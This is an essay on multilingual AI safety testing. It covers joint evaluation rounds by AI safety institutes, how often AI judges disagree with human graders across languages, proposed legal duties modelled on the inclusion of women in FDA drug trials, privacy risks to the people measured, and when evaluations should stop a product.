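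*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third round, to which Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks. The round tested agents, models that can use tools to carry out tasks. Pass rates were low partly because the agents were incompetent. In English, they failed to carry out about 30% of harmless tasks, and some of these failures counted as unsafe. Each model had only 156 tasks per language, so chance would typically move a score near 40% by about four points. The larger model did better in English than in other languages overall, but the smaller one did not.

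Human graders were the most valuable part of both rounds. In the second round, the AI judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu answers. In the third, the two AI judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The AI judges were usually too lenient. A government that used an AI judge to save money would therefore lose the most accuracy in some of the languages that most need testing.

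Local graders also noticed when a prompt no longer tested anything. Canadian participants, who worked on Cantonese, pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was harmless in Canada, where the copyright had expired.

The languages covered in joint testing depend on which ones the participating institutes can staff. Swahili was the only African language in the second and third rounds, and Nigeria doesn't belong to the network. Canada's work on Cantonese shows that an institute can cover a language from elsewhere, so Britain or another member could recruit Hausa speakers. An institute with an average budget, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard put at about $10 million, could afford this.

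The institutes' reports put little pressure on developers because they identify the models only as A and B. Readers can't tell which company's model did worse, so no company faces the public comparison that followed *Gender Shades*.

The network may also be moving on to other work. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a meeting in Seoul in July and plans for guidance on agents, but mentions no new multilingual round. The NAAIMES guide completed for that meeting helps outside evaluators run existing automated tests but does not cover building new ones, so it will be of little use to those whose language has no suitable test.

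### A legal duty to test on the people affected

AI companies have so far made promises about multilingual testing. In February 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and several Indian firms signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. One nonbinding commitment concerns tests across languages and cultures. Some of the same companies support the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, which sets a goal of making AI usable for 3.4 billion more people in their own languages within five years. It includes promises of benchmarks and progress reports, but no budget or penalty for missing the goal.

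Popken and Raman (2026), in *Building LLMs?*, report that no company they spoke to said it had evaluated harms in many countries at once. Their research began in 2023, so some of the companies may have done more since.

The history of women in American drug trials shows what a stronger rule might achieve. In 1977, after thalidomide and another drug had harmed children exposed to them in the womb, the FDA advised companies to exclude women who could become pregnant, even those using contraception, from the earliest trials of most new drugs. The agency reversed its advice in 1993, saying that trial participants should generally reflect the people who would take the drug and that companies should analyse results by sex. It did not require any particular trial to include women. A 1998 rule required companies to present results by sex when they applied for approval.

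In 2001 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on drug applications from the previous few years. Women made up 52% of participants overall but only 22% in the earliest safety trials, where the old advice had restricted their participation. About a third of the documents the office examined lacked the required results by sex. The 52% isn't clear evidence that reversing the advice worked, since FDA surveys in the 1980s had already found substantial numbers of women in later trials. But in 1992 the same office had judged that women were under-represented for most of the drugs it examined.

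The FDA approved the sleeping pill zolpidem in 1992 but did not halve the recommended starting dose for women until 2013. It made the change because women tend to clear the drug more slowly than men, and more of them still had high levels in their blood the next morning. Some pharmacologists have since questioned whether the lower dose was necessary. Either way, including women in trials did not automatically lead to separate doses for them.

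A law creating a similar duty for AI would need to specify the kinds of harm to test, require separate results for each group, and give a regulator the power to reject incomplete results. If it only required companies to include Hausa speakers somewhere in testing, a company could ask them only easy questions. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, but no comparable agency approves ordinary chatbots before release.

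Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit with results by sex and race. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite research that found fewer than 5% of the employers studied had published one. Some of the missing audits may not have been violations, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. The audits also don't have to cover disability or age, and a tool can pass the overall test even if it disadvantages a group at one stage of hiring.

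The EU AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to use test data that sufficiently represent the people and places the systems are meant for. The EU has postponed this requirement, along with other high-risk rules.

### Risks to the people measured

All five proposals become more dangerous if evaluators collect the wrong information, such as a list of users by caste, religion or sexuality, which could do great damage if a hostile government obtained it. But leaving out such information doesn't make a system fair. The builders of the child-welfare model left out indigenous status, yet indigenous children still received higher risk scores than other children, and the omission made the difference harder to monitor. The auditors recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only, so that the model could never use it.

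Many tests need no data about users. For example, a Hausa-speaking nurse can write test questions about tuberculosis without identifying a patient. Privacy is harder to protect when testing systems that make decisions about real people, because evaluators have to know who was affected. Withholding results for very small groups protects their members' privacy but may hide the worst failures.

People who help build tests face other risks. A company may pay them badly, ask for distressing work, or invite them once so that it can say it consulted the community. Bhatia and colleagues cite research finding that civil society groups distrust technology companies because contact is infrequent and the companies often fail to follow up. They recommend that both sides agree on the purpose and process, and that the company later explain how the advice changed the product. Mihalcea and colleagues want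 research funders to look for community leadership as well as participation. If participants can't add a category of harm that the company didn't want, the consultation is probably for show.

Giving communities more control raises another problem, because their members disagree. A panel of religious leaders might classify any friendly mention of a gay couple as harmful, while gay people in the same city might consider a refusal to discuss gay couples the real harm. Popken and Raman suggest building tests around specific human rights, which would give the minority a claim that a local majority couldn't simply override. But rights can conflict, as free expression and protection from abuse often do, and governments interpret them differently. Evaluators can at least record that many people find an answer offensive without concluding that a model must refuse to give it. They should also report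 the disagreement instead of publishing one supposedly local view.

### When a test should stop a product

Even a well-run test may change nothing, as the long delay over pulse oximeters showed. The teams in the 13 Eticas assessments shared their data and code willingly, but a team that followed every recommendation gained no certificate, contract or extra funding. A funder could hold back the last part of a grant until evaluators had repeated the test and found the problem fixed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that safety failures outside English may come from the model or from the filters around it, so evaluators would also have to test each separately to locate the fault. Nobody appears to have tried withholding grant money in this way for multilingual safety.

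Some systems should not be used at all. More diverse photographs would not have fixed the facial recognition system in Buenos Aires, because police were searching for people they had no legal right to search for. A court declared its use unconstitutional. A more accurate version might have made the abuse easier. Mihalcea and colleagues likewise caution that equal representation in an AI system can harm a group as well as help it. Evaluators therefore need to be free to recommend withdrawal, but those who depend on the developer for their next contract may be reluctant to do so.

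Withdrawing an AI system can also harm people. Popken and Raman interviewed 56 people in 24 countries and found that language models already fill gaps left by scarce lawyers, teachers and journalists. In Singapore's small claims tribunals, where no lawyers take part, a chatbot gives people legal information they might otherwise lack. A regulator considering whether to block a Hausa-language health chatbot should compare its errors with what families would do without it. Blocking it may save lives if they would ask a nurse instead, but it may make things worse if they would turn to an older model on a laptop.
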